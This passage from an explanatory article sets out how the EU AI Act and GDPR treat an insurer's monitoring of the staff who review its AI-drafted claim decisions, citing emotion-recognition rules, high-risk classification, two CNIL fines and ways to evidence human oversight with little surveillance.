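The law is clearer about software that monitors the reviewer. Annex III of the Act lists AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but not those that profile people. Profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's work performance, reliability or behaviour, according to *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. A gaze score for each reviewer would almost certainly count as profiling.

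So the insurer's drafting system could be unregulated while the camera monitoring its reviewers is classed as high-risk. From December 2027, the insurer would have to appoint a competent person to oversee the monitoring software, with the authority to overrule a bad attention score.

A tool that informs only the worker may fall outside this category. For example, the European Commission's *Employment* page excludes software that assesses people's progress in voluntary training and shares the results only with them. An unrecorded alert that only the reviewer sees looks similar, but she would receive it during her ordinary work, so the insurer should not assume that a regulator would exclude it too.

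The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The ban covers AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which the law firm Freshfields says includes facial expressions, typing patterns and posture.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban on emotion recognition at work doesn't cover a camera that detects a driver's drooping eyelids to prevent an accident, because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. The ban also has an exception for medical and safety purposes, which the Commission's guidelines interpret narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, and employers can't reuse the data for anything else. The exception doesn't extend to general monitoring of stress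 or burnout, so an insurer couldn't use it to justify analyzing reviewers' faces to learn whether the cameras were upsetting them.

Applied to the insurer, the rules probably work out like this:

| What the insurer installs | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Software that labels a reviewer bored or frustrated from her face | Banned |
| Software that scores her "engagement" from her face | Possibly banned, because the guidelines treat attitudes as emotions |
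| AI that scores where she looks and reports it to her manager | Allowed, but high-risk from December 2027 |
| An alert that only she sees, with no record | Arguably outside the high-risk category |
| A hand-kept tally of the planted faults she caught | Outside the Act, because it involves no AI |

### Data protection, and two French cases

Data protection law applies to all five rows that involve information about an identifiable reviewer, whether or not the employer uses AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the employer to have a specific, legitimate purpose for collecting the information, collect only what it needs for that purpose, and keep it only as long as necessary.

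Two decisions by the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, show how these principles limit monitoring. In December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000. The company's software treated employees as inactive if they didn't type or move the mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes, and the company could deduct unexplained inactivity from their pay. The software also took regular screenshots, and cameras filmed the staff continuously. The CNIL objected that people may be working when they aren't using a computer, for example in a meeting or on the phone. A reviewer reading a paper copy of a policy could make the same objection to a gaze camera.

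A year earlier, the CNIL had fined Amazon's French warehouse company over data from workers' handheld scanners. Among other things, the scanners recorded when a worker stopped scanning for ten minutes or more, or scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The CNIL considered it excessive to keep all this data on every worker, and the statistics derived from it, for 31 days. Amazon contested the decision, so it is better evidence of how the regulator reasons than of what a court would accept.

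### Proving oversight without recording everything

An employer that takes oversight seriously will want evidence of it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, warns that many companies assume an organisation chart documents their human oversight. A regulator investigating an unjustified refusal would reasonably ask who approved it, how long the reviewer had to decide, and whether the reviewer could have rejected it.

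The easiest way to show that a person reviewed a claim is to record everything the reviewer does, which data protection law discourages. The two laws also conflict on how long to keep records. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, while the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, thought 31 days was too long for detailed data on each warehouse worker. The conflict is partly avoidable, because Article 26 of the AI Act covers only the logs that the AI system generates automatically and makes the retention period subject to data protection law. It does not require the insurer to keep a video of the reviewer's face. But if the drafting system logs each approval and its time, the insurer can use the same log to show that a person reviewed a customer's claim and to rank reviewers by speed.

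The insurer could keep that log but let people open it only to investigate a particular claim or fault, and bar managers from using it to rank reviewers. It could delete gaze data immediately or never collect it. It could prove much of the rest without surveilling individuals, by recording the number of reviewers on duty, the time allowed per draft, the training they received, and the share of planted faults the team caught. The EDPS also mentions a proposal that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Team results would be better to publish than thousands of hours of video because they show whether review catches faults.

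Article 26 requires competent overseers, and pooled results don't show whether each reviewer is competent. A team that catches 80% of planted faults may include someone who catches 40%. The insurer therefore has a legitimate reason to look at a reviewer's individual results once she has been tested on enough planted faults for them to be reliable. She should know about this monitoring and be able to challenge a result. It records her decisions on a limited number of test drafts, so it intrudes far less than a camera that tracks her eyes all day.
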